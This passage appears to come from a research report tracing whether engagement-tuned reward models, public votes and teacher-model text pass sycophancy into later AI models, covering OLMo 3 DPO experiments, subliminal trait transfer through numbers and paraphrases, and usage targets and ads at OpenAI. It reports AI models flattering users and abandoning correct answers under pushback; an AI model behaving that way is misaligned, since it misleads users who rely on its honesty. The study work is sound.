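| AdLlama | Llama 2 Chat | The ad writer's weights | None |
| Chai's chatbot | GPT-J | The choice among four answers | None, though the data and reward models are public |
| Meta's characters | Llama 3.1 | The chatbot's weights | None |

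No published account so far shows any of these reward models, or the labels used to train them, being used to train a later general model. This is weak evidence against reuse, because developers of leading general models seldom list every reward model that scored an answer or filtered a dataset. Reuse could easily go unrecorded. Transfer from general models to products is easier to trace, since a paper about a product nearly always names the model it started from.

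### Votes that anyone can download

The use of public votes to train general models is much better documented. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat, which it later turned into AdLlama, with reward models that had learned partly from forum votes. *Llama 2* (2023) lists about 1.4 million comparisons by Meta's annotators, 1,038,480 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 74,882 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit. Meta sampled from these sources in different proportions, so the counts don't show how much weight the votes had in training. It kept the public data because they caused no visible harm and might stop the chatbot from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

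SHP builds preference pairs from Reddit votes, and it counts a comment as preferred only if it has more votes and hasn't been visible for longer, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). For example, an answer posted at noon with 50 votes is preferred to one posted at ten with 20. If the earlier answer had more votes, the pair would be excluded, because the lead may only reflect the extra two hours. The dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice.

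Several open projects have used SHP. *UltraFeedback* (2023) took more than a quarter of the training pairs for its reward model, UltraRM, from SHP. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) listed 93,301 SHP pairs among its training data, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tested 500,000 pairs from a successor dataset that adds Stack Exchange. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used SteamSHP, a reward model built on Reddit votes, to judge whether models trained on four Reddit forums had improved.

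Whether this counts as inheriting from engagement optimization depends on how one interprets an upvote. Training a model to write what people would upvote does tune it for a measured reaction, but people may upvote an answer because it is correct, funny, or in line with what the forum's members already believe. Most voters also didn't ask the question, so if Shapira and colleagues are right about people who judge answers to their own prompts, forum voters should favor sycophantic answers less than chatbot users who give thumbs-ups do.

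Reddit votes are also a limited guide to what people like in a chatbot. In Meta's tests for Llama 2, a larger SteamSHP model picked the preferred answer 75.7% of the time on SHP's Reddit comparisons but only 52.8% on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons.

The largest known use of forum votes comes from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The Stack Exchange model outperformed the Reddit and Quora models on all five sets of tests. The team then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, fine-tuned them on ordinary preference data, and used them in Qwen's internal RLHF pipeline. Scores on the company's own evaluations rose by 4% to 8%. A major developer has therefore used votes from another company's website in its post-training,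 although Wang and colleagues don't say which released models, if any, this affected.

The reward models seem to have learned mostly to recognize good answers from those votes. A reward model trained only on votes from the mathematics forum, where people seldom upvote a proof for its warmth, predicted general preferences nearly as well as one trained on votes from the whole network. With more training, the reward models got better at spotting factual errors and at rejecting well-written answers that missed the question. They also relied less on length. Early in training, one was right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer but only 57% of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one, and nearly all its later improvement came on the second kind. None of the benchmarks tested whether the reward model favors agreeing with a mistaken user, so such a bias could have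 gone unnoticed.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Votes from Chatbot Arena are more likely to carry a bias toward flattery, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters there often favored answers endorsing mistaken moral claims. NVIDIA has used these votes in training a general model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports training the reward model for its RLHF stage on a subset of a 140,000-vote arena dataset, along with the annotated preference set HelpSteer3 and model-written safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using the same collection and a similar recipe for another model.

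This is the clearest recent case of users' reactions on one service helping to train general models elsewhere, but it does not show that those models inherited persuasive tendencies. An arena vote is a deliberate comparison of two answers, closer to a paid rater's judgment than to a click or a return visit. NVIDIA's reward model also lists the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before scoring them, which might expose some empty praise. Only an experiment could show whether the arena votes made either model more sycophantic.

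Developers have practical reasons not to rely on arena votes alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared public preference sets by training reward models on them. The model trained on one set of 55,000 arena votes averaged 62.5 across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.8 for one trained on a version of UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI judge. The arena-trained model was better at predicting other arena votes (67.1 against 64.4) and slightly better at recognizing correct answers on a related test. It did much worse on RM-Bench (55.6 against 71.8), which includes spotting factual errors that researchers had inserted into answers. The sets also differ in size, so the gap isn't due only to who voted.

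Open projects reuse finished reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) built a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, at least 31,000 of which were labeled by ArmoRM, an existing open reward model. Any bias in ArmoRM could therefore enter reward models trained on those pairs, even if their developers never used ArmoRM. The same could happen with an engagement reward model. Chai's is public, but its data do not appear in the lists of preference data for Llama 2, UltraRM or Nemotron 3 Nano.

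### What a reward model takes from its own base model

A reused reward model would pass on biases from its pretrained base model as well as the preferences in its labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 prompts, such as a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence relatively high, and the Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to forms of "Love".

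Even before post-training, the underlying language models differed in the same way in how likely they were to produce these words. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants, using identical data and settings, and the gap narrowed during training. In one series, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after that much data. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their method is designed to preserve more of the starting model.

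The experiments show that a reward model can keep tendencies that nobody put into its labels, though the main tests used one-word answers, and ranking "love" above "freedom" isn't sycophancy. This matters because companies sometimes start a reward model from a chatbot, as Meta did for Llama 2 so that the reward model would have the chatbot's knowledge. If a company did the same with a chatbot tuned for engagement, its next reward model might start out favoring that chatbot's style, even if every new label came from careful raters. Deleting the old thumbs-up data would not remove that preference. Meta's character team started its main reward models from Llama 3.1 instead.

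Christian and colleagues also use a piece of mathematics that makes reuse possible when nobody has kept the reward model. Rearranging the formula for an ideally trained model, which Shapira and colleagues also used, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Anyone who has both the tuned chatbot $\pi$ and its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can therefore estimate what the tuning rewarded. If tuning doubled the probability of an answer that opens with a compliment and left a plain answer's unchanged, the first has a reward $\beta \log 2$ higher. The estimate is unreliable for words that both models almost never use, so Christian and colleagues give those little weight. DPO leaves an implicit reward model behind in the same way.

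These results also give researchers a reason to keep the starting model the same when they test the effect of public votes. If they compared a Llama-based reward model trained on arena votes with a Gemma-based one trained on paid raters' choices, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the starting model or the training data. A fair test would train several reward models from one starting model, each on the same number of preference pairs from a different source, such as Reddit, Stack Exchange, Chatbot Arena or paid annotators. Using only public materials, researchers could then train the same assistant with each reward model and count how often it praised bad work.

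### What companies would have to disclose

Reward models inside companies are harder to trace. To settle whether an engagement reward model affected a general model, a developer would have to list every model whose scores were used in the general model's training, including those that only filtered data or picked among candidate answers. It would also have to name each one's starting checkpoint and the source of its labels, and say whether any prompts came from an engagement product, given what happened with Meta's emojis.

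*Llama 2* provides part of the needed disclosure. It gives counts for each preference dataset and states that the SFT examples contained no Meta user data, but that statement covers only one stage of training. Even a broader promise not to train on users' reactions would not cover paid rankings like those behind Meta's characters, so developers should also disclose the instructions given to raters.

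A complete list would show only whether engagement data entered the training. To measure how the data changed the assistant, the company would have to train the same assistant with and without the borrowed reward model, much as Meta did when it varied the weight on hearts. Disclosing whether the data was used would take much less work. Meta could state in the technical report for its next general model whether the training used any reward model, label or conversation from its ad tool or its characters.

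## How sycophancy passes through text written by earlier models

A model trained on text from another company's chatbot can pick up the behavior that the chatbot's reward model rewarded, even if the developer never had access to that reward model. Such text is easy to get because anyone with an account can collect a chatbot's answers, many open datasets consist of them, and web crawlers gather the ones users post. Experiments show that a model can become more sycophantic when trained on other models' answers, even when those answers contain no visible sycophancy. But nobody has shown that engagement data made any of the models that wrote those answers sycophantic.

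### Three ways to learn from another model

The simplest way for sycophancy to pass to a later model is imitation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If a teacher model opens a quarter of its answers with a compliment, a student model that imitates it well will open about a quarter of its own answers that way.

Preference training can use two teacher models' answers to the same prompts. A judge, often a third model, may pick the better answer, or the developer may assume the stronger teacher's answer is better.

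The third way is pretraining on web text, which can pass on sycophancy without anyone intending it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the term "lineage" for a chain of models that learn from one another's output, and point out that web text can create one by accident. Quality filters trained partly on model-written answers, such as DataComp-LM's, probably keep more chatbot text than random selection would.

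### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

Blank and colleagues traced the effect of preference pairs in OLMo-3-7B, the Allen Institute's open assistant. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways that didn't name another answer, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." A model's sycophancy rate was the share of correct answers it then changed to wrong ones. OLMo 3's rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

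Its developers had used about 260,000 preference pairs in the DPO stage. For 125,000 of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. This method, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two answers. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 compared answers from 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

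Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT version on each of the two large sets separately. The GPT-judged pairs produced a rate of 21%. The pairs from the two Qwen teachers produced 35% (38% in the paper's appendix), which was more than the full mixture did. With their labels reversed, the same Qwen pairs produced 0.6%.

Reversing the labels does not solve the problem, because the student also picked up the small teacher's weaknesses. The student's accuracy on the full set of test questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often reached the length limit without choosing an answer.

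Evidence from a second model, Tülu 3, supports the view that the choice of teachers matters more than DPO itself. Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model judge answers from a varied pool, and the DPO stage lowered the sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write new answers, DPO raised the rate to 27%. This helps explain why preference training increases sycophancy in some open models and reduces it in others.

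Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the same OLMo 3 model. In their test, the user's objections escalate from a simple rebuttal to one with citations, and DPO raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Results in the appendix by Blank and colleagues may explain why. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, which left little room for an increase. DPO seems to have made the model yield to weaker challenges that it had previously resisted.

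### The log-ratio of the teachers' rates

The student learned from a contrast between two models, and the mathematics of DPO shows what such a contrast rewards. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, one from each model, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen}) = \frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

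where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that each teacher would write a given answer. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

DPO therefore rewards whatever $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, including unintended habits. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues approximate this reward with the log-ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two teachers' sycophancy rates. The approximation is rough because the rates come from challenges to quiz answers, which are almost absent from the training pairs.

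Qwen3-32B has a rate of 13.6% and Qwen3-0.6B has one of 0.6%. Before rounding, the rates differ 22.5-fold, which gives

$$\ln 22.5 \approx 3.11$$

Reversing the labels gives −3.11, and two equally sycophantic teachers would give 0. The log-ratio depends only on the proportion between the two rates, so a pair with rates of 45% and 2% would have the same log-ratio as the Qwen pair. This is how the student could end up giving in more than twice as often as the teacher whose answers it learned to prefer.

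To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 new students from the same OLMo 3 starting point. They used nine teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and always took both members of a pair from one family. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). These are some of the pairs:

| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
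|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Llama 3 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3 1B (24.2%) | +0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

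### Sycophancy or ability

The middle rows of the table fit the theory badly. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet training the student to prefer the 14B model's answers roughly doubled its sycophancy rate, from 12% to 24.5%. Training it to prefer the 4B model's answers cut the rate to 6.6%. The two Llama models are almost equally sycophantic, yet the student's rate still rose to 22%.

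These students followed the more capable teacher. In most pairs, the more capable teacher is also the more sycophantic, so either difference could produce the overall correlation. The appendix lists every teacher's accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test that supplied the questions. Across the 16 pairs there, the difference in the teachers' accuracy accounts for about 80% of the variation in the students' rates, and the log-ratio accounts for 77%.

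The results for the OLMo 2 teachers suggest the opposite. The smaller teacher is more sycophantic, and the student became more sycophantic when it learned to prefer that teacher's answers. Sixteen pairs from three families are too few to determine which difference matters more, and both may contribute.

The 22.5-fold gap also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a wrong answer, Qwen3-0.6B gave in 59% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen3-32B. The small model was therefore steadfast only when the user objected without suggesting another answer. Perhaps a student that learns to write like a strong model instead of a weak one becomes more responsive to the user's latest message, and some of that responsiveness looks like sycophancy in this test. If this guess is right, the student's sycophancy came from the contrast in ability between the two models, not from a trait that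 one teacher passed on.

If the teachers' sycophancy causes the result, an engagement-tuned teacher could pass its flattery to student models at other companies. If the teachers' ability causes it, two equally capable teachers would produce much the same student, even if only one had been trained on users' reactions.

### No bad examples to remove

Blank and colleagues searched the OLMo 3 preference data for examples that might have taught the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one exchange. The user corrects a fact in 11 of those pairs, and the chatbot does not abandon a correct answer in any of them.

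The student became more sycophantic even though its training data appeared to favor honest correction. Shapira and colleagues' theory would suggest that the data might have rewarded agreement in general, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 judge whether each answer endorsed the user's position. About 6% of both the chosen and the rejected answers did. In pairs where only one answer endorsed a false claim, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Where only one endorsed a true claim, it was chosen 87.3% of the time.

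Filtering didn't help either. The researchers ranked preference pairs by comparing each pair's effect on the model's activations with the overall change DPO had produced. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior, but here removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. A second method, meant to find the pairs that most favor a sycophantic model, picked 25,000 that worked no better than a random 25,000 under OLMo 3's usual training settings.

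The amount of data mattered more than which pairs it contained. The sycophancy rate was 14% with 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen teachers, 27% with 50,000, and 31% with 75,000, which is about the level of the released DPO model. A developer could therefore discard more than 70% of the preference data and still get about as much sycophancy.

Six other training methods that, like DPO, learn from both preferred and rejected answers gave similar rates, between 32% and 45%. The 45% figure is unreliable because the student trained with that method often failed to give a readable answer. One of the six was KTO, which Williams and colleagues used to train chatbots on simulated ratings. Imitating only the preferred answers raised the rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

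So imitation accounts for some of the effect, though less than contrast does. This supports the suspicion that Tülu 3's SFT examples passed on habits of the models that wrote them. Blank and colleagues suggest that developers choose teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or draw answers from a large pool of models so that no single one dominates.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

The OLMo 3 result resembles subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed outputs that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student model, a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student named owls as its favorite animal more often than it had before training. A tendency to flatter might likewise pass through recipes or computer code that contain no flattery.

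Researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues attributed it to one fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. They found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student model trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty, close to the original model's 9%.

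Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw the effect only with low-rank training, but they interpret this as evidence of a mechanism. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. That shift makes the teacher more likely to mention owls in conversation and also changes which numbers it writes, in ways that mean nothing to a reader. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns the same shift and so also comes to prefer owls. In their tests, undoing the shift in the trained student removed over half of the new preference. Models from other families represent concepts differently, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between families.

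"Artifact" may be too strong a word, because training all of the student's weights does transmit the preference with a suitable learning rate and far more data, up to a million number sequences instead of the usual 10,000. Companies train on datasets at least that large.

Ordinary prose can carry preferences too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences for particular animals passed through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. The effect was strong for two of the five animals, but the experiment did not cover traits that matter for safety. According to *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City and Ronald Reagan between model families. Paraphrasing the data does not reliably prevent transfer. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), student models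 often acquired the trait from paraphrased data, while a modified training method called liminal training reduced the transfer.

The two main objections to subliminal learning don't apply to the OLMo 3 experiments. Blank and colleagues trained all of the student's weights with the developers' own settings, and the Qwen and Llama teachers came from different model families than the student. The students probably became sycophantic because of something in the teachers' answers that a model from another family could learn, even though the judge and the filters didn't find it. Developers routinely train on text from other companies' models, so this result is more relevant to real products than the experiments with owls and numbers.

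### Over several generations

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy and six other traits grow stronger as they pass from one model to the next. They gave models one of the traits and trained each new model on its predecessor's answers to questions about personal problems. Every new model started from the same original, so only the text passed from one to the next. The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, a mystical, gushing tone lasted for at least 20 rounds but didn't get stronger.

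To imitate pretraining on web text, Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents for their successors. A trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, usually when there was very little data, and the writing tended to deteriorate as the trait grew. They didn't test sycophancy in this setting because it is hard to define in a document that addresses no user. Each new base model is also trained from scratch on web text that mixes chatbot output with everything else, so sycophancy seems more likely to fade than grow. But the experiment was many orders of magnitude smaller than real pretraining, and no one has measured how much sycophancy a base model picks up from the chatbot answers in its corpus.

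Preference training was the exception, with traits growing reliably when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), started each model from the previous one instead of the original, and always labeled the newer model's answers as preferred. This resembles a company repeatedly updating one chatbot whose users keep preferring the latest version. Restarting from the original model each time, as Meta did with its characters, mostly prevented the growth. The DPO runs tested four traits, including superstitious optimism, but did not test sycophancy.

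Vo and colleagues tracked a hidden preference for owls through ten generations of models trained only on numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. Their first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Two of the three lineages began with teachers chosen because many of their outputs passed the filter, so a typical lineage might lose the preference faster.

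Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. Adding this shift to the untrained original model made it mention owls even without the prompt. A developer who tested such a student in only one setting could wrongly conclude that the trait had disappeared. A company might miss flattery in the same way if it tested a student under its own system prompt and other businesses then used the model with different ones.

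### Where the teachers' sycophancy came from

This counts as inheritance only if engagement data made a teacher more sycophantic. The teachers in the OLMo 3 experiments are public models from companies that disclose only part of their training. The closest link to engagement data is the Qwen team's use of Stack Exchange votes, which may not have affected Qwen3-32B at all.

GPT-4o, which helped write Tülu 3's SFT examples, is a more suggestive case. But Tülu 3 came out in 2024, before the update that made GPT-4o notorious for flattery, and OpenAI hasn't said how much earlier versions learned from users' ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, can't trace how preference training had affected the commercial models that wrote much of the SFT data in their study.

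A simpler explanation is that a strong teacher may be more sycophantic than a weak one because it is larger. Within the Llama 3 family, the sycophancy rate rises from 24% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 45% in the 8-billion one, and within Qwen3 the largest model has by far the highest rate. Sycophancy doesn't always increase with size, as the OLMo 2 models show. Still, a developer who pairs a strong teacher with a weak one will often create a gap in sycophancy without using any user feedback, so OLMo 3 could have become just as sycophantic even if no one had ever collected user ratings.

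These experiments therefore support the claim that if engagement training makes a teacher model more sycophantic, its students may become more sycophantic too. Nobody has yet traced a single trait from users' reactions to a teacher and then to its student.

### An experiment with matched teachers

The missing experiment would start with two teachers, $E$ and $N$, that share a base model, SFT data and every reward except one. Only $E$ would also learn from users' reactions. Researchers would choose checkpoints with equal accuracy and similar answer lengths, so that a difference in ability could not produce the result. Both teachers would then answer the same ordinary prompts, none of them about flattery or disagreement.

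The clearest test would be to train one student by DPO to prefer $E$'s answers over $N$'s, and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. If $E$ is one and a half times as sycophantic as $N$, the log-ratio is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ for the first student and −0.41 for the second. A line fitted to the 16 teacher pairs rises by about 6.4 percentage points per unit of log-ratio, so it predicts a difference of about 5 points between the students. If ability was the cause in the earlier experiments, the difference should be close to zero.

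Developers rarely train on a pair like that, so a second test should follow their practice and pair each teacher with the same weak model. The student of $E$ would then have a log-ratio only 0.41 higher than the student of $N$, and the predicted difference would shrink to 2 to 3 points. The test questions alone create an uncertainty of about 1 point for each student, and separate training runs add more, so researchers would need to train several students of each kind. A third test would train students to imitate each teacher. A fourth would add text by one of the teachers to the last tenth of a base model's pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI.

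The students should come from a different model family than the teachers, and researchers should train all of the students' weights, so that a positive result would apply to ordinary development. The tests should also go beyond quiz questions, because a student could hold firm on facts and still praise a bad business plan, and the heart reactions at Meta mostly rewarded warmth.

Training the student models would be fairly cheap, since Blank and colleagues trained more than a dozen for one paper. Good teacher models are harder to get because few people outside the companies have enough reactions from real users. Chai's public conversations could supply a rough version of this data. Meta is in the best position to do the experiment because it has already trained its assistant with and without users' heart reactions, but it would have to make the teachers equally capable before they wrote any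 training examples.

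## What staff, metrics and business goals carry over

Staff who move from social media companies to AI companies may bring routines that influence which behavior developers reward, even if the companies share no data. This could make later models more flattering or manipulative than they would have been under other management. For example, a manager who spent years raising a social network's daily users might set a similar target for a chatbot and let A/B tests decide which version to release. Reporters have documented usage targets at OpenAI fairly well, but it is much less clear that former social media staff brought those targets or that the targets changed a particular model.

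### How a usage target could change a model

A target such as "more daily users", which doesn't appear in any training formula, affects a model through managers' decisions about what raters should look for, how much weight users' reactions get, and which finished candidate to release. The best-documented example is OpenAI's decision to release the HH version of GPT-4o, which had won its A/B test, despite testers' misgivings.

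Choosing releases this way can make a chatbot more flattering even if nobody trains it on users' reactions. Suppose a company makes $n$ candidates for each update and releases the one that brings the most people back. If return rates and flattery both follow bell curves, with a correlation of $\rho$ across the candidates, then the released version is on average more flattering than a typical candidate by

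$$\rho \times m_n \ \text{standard deviations}$$

where $m_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.16 for five candidates. With an invented correlation of 0.2, flattery would account for only 4% of the variation in return rates, and the gain would be 0.23 standard deviations, which testers could easily miss. After six updates, each built on the last, the total would be about 1.4. This assumes that the candidates keep varying as much as before and that nobody corrects the drift.

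A company can also meet a usage target by cutting prices, adding languages or improving image generation. The target creates pressure to make the model more persuasive, but only a test of the model can show whether that happened.

### Who moved between companies

Huang, Woo and Palazzolo (2025), in *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era*, counted LinkedIn profiles for The Information and found that about 630 of OpenAI's 3,000 employees, roughly a fifth, had worked for Meta. These former Meta staff included Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook who runs OpenAI's applications business, and OpenAI's chief marketing officer and head of recruiting. Huang and colleagues also reported that an employee-led task force circulated a survey early in 2025 about whether OpenAI's culture was becoming too much like Meta's, and later broadened it to cover big technology companies.

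The count includes every kind of job and doesn't show how many of these people had worked on feeds or now make decisions about training. Meta had about 75,000 employees, and Huang and colleagues considered it nearly impossible for a company of OpenAI's size to avoid hiring its former employees. Few other companies have people who have run products for billions of users.

Business Insider analyzed OpenAI's hiring more broadly, using data from the workforce research firm Live Data Technologies. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline* summarizes the analysis and reports that Google was the largest source, with about a quarter of hires. TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* reports that nearly half of the people hired between 2023 and 2026 came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft. That figure is a poor measure of experience optimizing for engagement, since Apple and Microsoft earn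 most of their money from devices and software.

Staff move the other way too. In June 2025, four OpenAI researchers joined Meta's new superintelligence team, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The most specific link is the author list of Nie and colleagues' paper on Meta's character chatbots. By publication, three of the 22 authors had left Meta, two for OpenAI and one for xAI. Another 18 belonged to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI organization, so people who had tuned chatbots for engagement were already working there. The affiliations don't show what the three who left do now, and they may have brought caution to their new jobs, since their paper warns against using predictions of users' reactions as a direct reward.

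### Usage targets at OpenAI

The dates of OpenAI's decisions, and the backgrounds of the people behind them, give a rough test of whether Meta's staff brought the targets.

| Date | Decision or event | Person most closely involved |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI starts tracking how often people use ChatGPT | Nick Turley, formerly of Dropbox and Instacart |
| 2024 | A memo sets a goal of a billion weekly users | Kevin Weil, formerly of Meta |
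| April 2025 | OpenAI releases HH after its A/B test | Turley |
| Summer 2025 | Simo addresses her first all-hands meeting at OpenAI | Simo, formerly of Meta |
| October 2025 | A "Code Orange" memo includes a goal of 5% more daily users | Turley |
| January 2026 | OpenAI announces ads in ChatGPT | Simo |

Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries on the record that the first step was hiring an audience measurement company, which OpenAI later bought, to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered whether people used the product, because until then a successful project had been one that impressed researchers. The tracking began before Weil or Simo arrived, on the initiative of Turley, who had worked in file storage and grocery delivery, not social media.

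Weil's memo is better evidence for the claim about staff. Soon after joining as chief product officer, Weil set the billion-user goal and wrote that ChatGPT should pass the "toothbrush test," meaning people should use it every day. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among the executives who objected, preferring to build a good product that would attract users on its own. Huang and colleagues attribute this account to one former employee. The toothbrush test comes from Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, so the influence isn't purely Meta's.

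OpenAI returned to a usage target after making ChatGPT safer. In the October 2025 memo, Turley told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries got this from four employees with access to the company's Slack, which is strong sourcing for a leak, but they don't report any resulting change to training.

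People who use a chatbot more aren't necessarily better off. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but a company that measures success by daily users would count them as successes whether or not the chatbot made them unhappy.

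### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives a company another reason to want more users. Sam Altman once called ads a "last resort," but by October 2025 he was praising the ones on Instagram. Huang and colleagues report that some people in OpenAI's focus groups assumed ChatGPT already ranked its answers by sponsorship, and that some employees used this finding to argue for introducing ads.

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. On August 31, it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the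 number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

OpenAI is also testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. A person who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot the advertiser sponsors.

Google has also tested ads in the AI Mode of its search engine. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app. The ads would be based on what several messages in a conversation suggest a person might buy. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) attributes the plan to slowing growth in Google's existing ad business.

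Most ChatGPT ad campaigns now use bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as sales. When advertisers pay by the click, revenue is roughly

$$\text{users} \times \frac{\text{conversations}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{ads}}{\text{conversation}} \times P(\text{click}) \times \text{price per click}$$

All else being equal, 5% more users means 5% more revenue. At the August rate, ads brought in less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users, while a year of the Go plan costs $96 in the US. Many of those users never see an ad, so ads bring in more for each user who does, but a business that earns so little per person depends on a great many people coming back.

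### What OpenAI keeps apart

OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter answers, and that by default ChatGPT can't see the ads a person gets. Clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory of that person.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the ad system in more detail. A language model with its own post-training reads the conversation and suggests ads. Other software checks each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement, and an auction decides the placement and price. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. If the ad system fails, the answer still arrives on time, because the ad and answer systems use different models, services and code.

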